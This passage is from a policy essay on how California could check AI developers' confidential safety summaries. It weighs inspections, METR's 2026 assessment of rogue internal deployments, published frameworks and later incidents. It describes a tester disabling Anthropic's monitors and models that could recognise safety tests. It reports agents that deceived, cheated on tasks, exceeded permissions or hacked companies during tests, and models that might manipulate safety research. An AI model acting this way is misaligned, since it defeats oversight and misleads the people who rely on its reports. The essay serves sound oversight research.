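This problem is less serious for a few well-known companies that file quarterly reports. An official who receives a summary can ask for the tests behind it, but wouldn't know to ask about a model that the summary leaves out. A better first request would be a list of every model that staff used for research or coding during the quarter, with the tests the company ran on each.

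California's Attorney General can investigate without a tip. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the state's Supreme Court accepted that a government department may investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. The Attorney General could therefore pick one of each developer's four summaries at random every year and demand the records behind it. If a developer lied in one summary, there would be a 25 percent chance that the state would check that one. The developer wouldn't know in advance which summary would be chosen, as in Gujarat, where engineers repeated a random sample of pollution readings.

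An inspection has limits even if the company cooperates. Kwon and Casper describe an internal system as a node in a changing network where models call other models, edit code and launch training runs. An inspector who tested one model by itself could miss behaviour that appears only when several work together. Many officials would also need help to understand what they found. LawAI recommends that the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General get access to specialists.

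Companies don't always cooperate, either. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. Congress may also start demanding information in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, among others. A committee could ask for a copy of a confidential summary and question the executive who approved it. Section 1001 would cover false statements to an authorised investigation.

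### METR's tests of internal models

The best example of outside checking is an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In May 2026, METR published a report on the danger that AI agents inside developers might escape control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, such as how their staff used the models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far.

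METR looked for signs that agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

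Some of METR's evidence came from its own tests, and some came from the companies:

| Question | What METR tested or observed | What the companies supplied |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | Results on six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks | Accounts of how staff used agents |
| Would they misbehave? | Agents' cheating in METR's own tests | Private reports of incidents and results of internal tests |
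| Would monitoring catch them? | Agents' performance without written reasoning, and an attack on Anthropic's monitors | Descriptions of monitoring, and statements about how they had trained the models |

METR could therefore have noticed if a company had greatly understated what its model could do. It was less able to check how widely staff used the model. It also relied on the companies' statements that they hadn't deliberately trained their models to produce reasoning that looked easy to follow. If such a statement were false, METR would have had less reason to expect monitoring of the model's reasoning to work.

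The test at Anthropic was the closest to a real inspection. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) say in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. According to METR, Rein disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort while standing in for an AI model. But the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes, so METR thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

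If Anthropic had told California that an agent couldn't get past its monitors, the insider test METR describes could have shown that the claim was too strong. No customer or journalist could have run that test. However, METR describes such a test only at Anthropic, so its account provides little evidence about the other companies' monitoring.

METR assessed the danger from the models, not the honesty of the companies' reports to governments. The companies also took part voluntarily, so a developer with something to hide could refuse access, or limit it, as OpenAI did when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. Even an evaluator who noticed a false summary might hesitate to report it, because the developer could retaliate by no longer working with them. LawAI notes that SB 53 gives evaluation companies no protection against retaliation.

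*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory outside testing that month. Illinois's audits and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would also make some outside checking compulsory. An evaluator would learn most from documents that the company had written for its own use, because an engineer who writes a test log for her colleagues has less reason to make the result look good than a manager who writes a summary for the state. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic gave METR internal documents for an earlier review and answered its questions about them.

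### The written record

Charnock and colleagues are more optimistic about developers' honesty. They argue that companies have only "weak incentives to mislead" in their reports, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they manage the risks of internal use. Regulators can use this written record if a safety claim later turns out to be incomplete, inaccurate or misleading.

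A published framework makes a false report easier to discover. Suppose the fictional company has promised to stop using any model that switches off its monitor in more than 1 percent of test runs. An official who reads the quarterly summary can ask for the exact rate, and the company can't easily claim the number is unimportant. The Midas Project used OpenAI's published framework in this way when it challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

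But a framework contains a company's promises, not its test results. The fictional company promises in its framework to stop using a dangerous model, and falsely reports in its summary that it has found none. An official could read both documents and find them consistent, because the official doesn't have the test logs that contradict the summary. Charnock and colleagues' argument applies to claims "later found" to be wrong, so it assumes that someone discovers the error, which is difficult for an internal model.

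The published promise could even give a company a reason to lie, because admitting the three failures would show that the company had to stop using its model or break its own rules. A company that had made no such promise could admit the failures and say that it considered them acceptable.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports may be hard to verify and that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check. This fits Kwon and Casper's finding that regulators have to accept companies' descriptions at face value, but it doesn't fit very well with Charnock and colleagues' claim in the next paragraph that the incentives are weak. A written record makes a lie easier to prove once someone has evidence against it, but a developer that expects nobody to get that evidence has little to fear from the record.

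When a developer releases a model, it sometimes describes how its staff used the model beforehand. California could compare such statements with the summaries it received earlier. For example, Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosures that staff had widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of development, and that the company had set aside 24 hours for safety tests before making an early version widely available internally. If a summary had said that only a few researchers used Mythos, the company would have to explain the difference. This check doesn't work for a model that the company never releases.

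The state could also ask more precise questions. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers report what proportion of changes to their model training systems a human expert reviews, and how they have tested their safeguards. The state could check a claim such as "Human experts reviewed 80 percent of changes" against a log. Asking the same questions every quarter would also reveal sudden changes, though a company could still invent a plausible series of numbers.

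### Later events

Some false reports will come to light because the model does something that outsiders notice, as happened with the attack at Hugging Face in July 2026. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test that led to the attack. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

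Events like these can contradict a security claim that no outsider could have tested beforehand. If a developer had told a regulator that its test environment had no internet connection, an intrusion at another company would be strong evidence that this was wrong. It wouldn't show whether the developer knew, because the connection might have been a mistake that nobody had noticed, as Anthropic's account suggests.

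Waiting for a later event is also a poor way to find most false reports. Kwon and Casper warn that regulators may learn about an accident but not about the operations that led to it. A model that inserts subtle errors into safety research might never cause an incident that anyone could trace back to it. If an accident does reveal a false report, officials learn of it too late to prevent the harm that the report was supposed to help them avoid.

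It may also come too late for a penalty. Federal prosecutors normally have five years to bring a charge under § 1001. California generally gives the state only one year to sue for a penalty set by statute, and that limit probably applies to SB 53. A court might allow more time if the developer had hidden the falsehood, but the developer would have a serious argument that a summary from two years earlier was too old to punish.

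### Reports that are honest but wrong

A developer can also send a false report because it believes its own tests. Suppose the fictional company runs its monitoring test 200 times and sees no interference. Even if the test detects interference every time it occurs, the model's true interference rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a model given 10,000 tasks a day would switch off its monitor about 150 times a day.

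That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in real work. A model that recognised the test could behave well in all 200 runs and then switch off its monitor during real work. Volkswagen's engineers built software to recognise emissions tests, but an AI model might learn to recognise a safety test without anyone at the company intending it.

The head of safety could report a false result that a model had produced and every human at the company believed. Developers use internal models to run evaluations and do safety research, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, could manipulate that research. The concern is realistic because METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely acted deceptively or went beyond their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. In some apparently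 successful attempts at long tasks, they had cheated.

Laws against lying would not solve this problem. If the head of safety tested the model to the best available standards, her honest mistake would probably not be punishable under § 1001, SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. A court can treat what an employee knows as known to the company, but it probably would not do the same for a model, because a model isn't a legal person. SB 53 requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them, but the 15-day deadline starts only when they discover the deception.

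Liability can still discourage a company from claiming more than it knows. If a model interferes with monitoring but didn't do so in testing, the company could truthfully report "We saw no interference in 200 test runs", but "Our model does not interfere with monitoring" would be false, and the company might struggle to show that one set of tests made that claim reasonable. A careful summary would also say whether the company had checked that the model couldn't recognise the test. A higher penalty wouldn't help a company that had taken this care and was still wrong.

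Before any of the American state laws existed, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warned in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers might misreport information deliberately or by accident. They suggested penalties for negligent as well as deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it. SB 53 adopted penalties but not independent auditors.

Kolt and colleagues also warned that a duty to disclose test results could discourage developers from testing rigorously. SB 53 creates that risk because it requires developers to summarise only the assessments they carry out. If a company never tests whether its model can disable a monitor, it has no failed test to hide, and its employees have no false result to report. Kolt and colleagues proposed protecting companies from legal liability for taking part in the reporting scheme, which would reduce the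 legal risk of finding a bad result. A regulator could also specify which tests a developer must run.

Whistleblowers and subpoenas are of limited use in discovering an honest mistake. An employee can report only what she suspects, and the records would contain the same wrong result the company reported. Outside evaluators have a better chance of finding the mistake because they can use different tests, which the model may not recognise, and can attack the company's monitors, as METR did at Anthropic. Evaluators can be fooled too, so a regulator would learn more from two that used different methods than from one that repeated the company's test.
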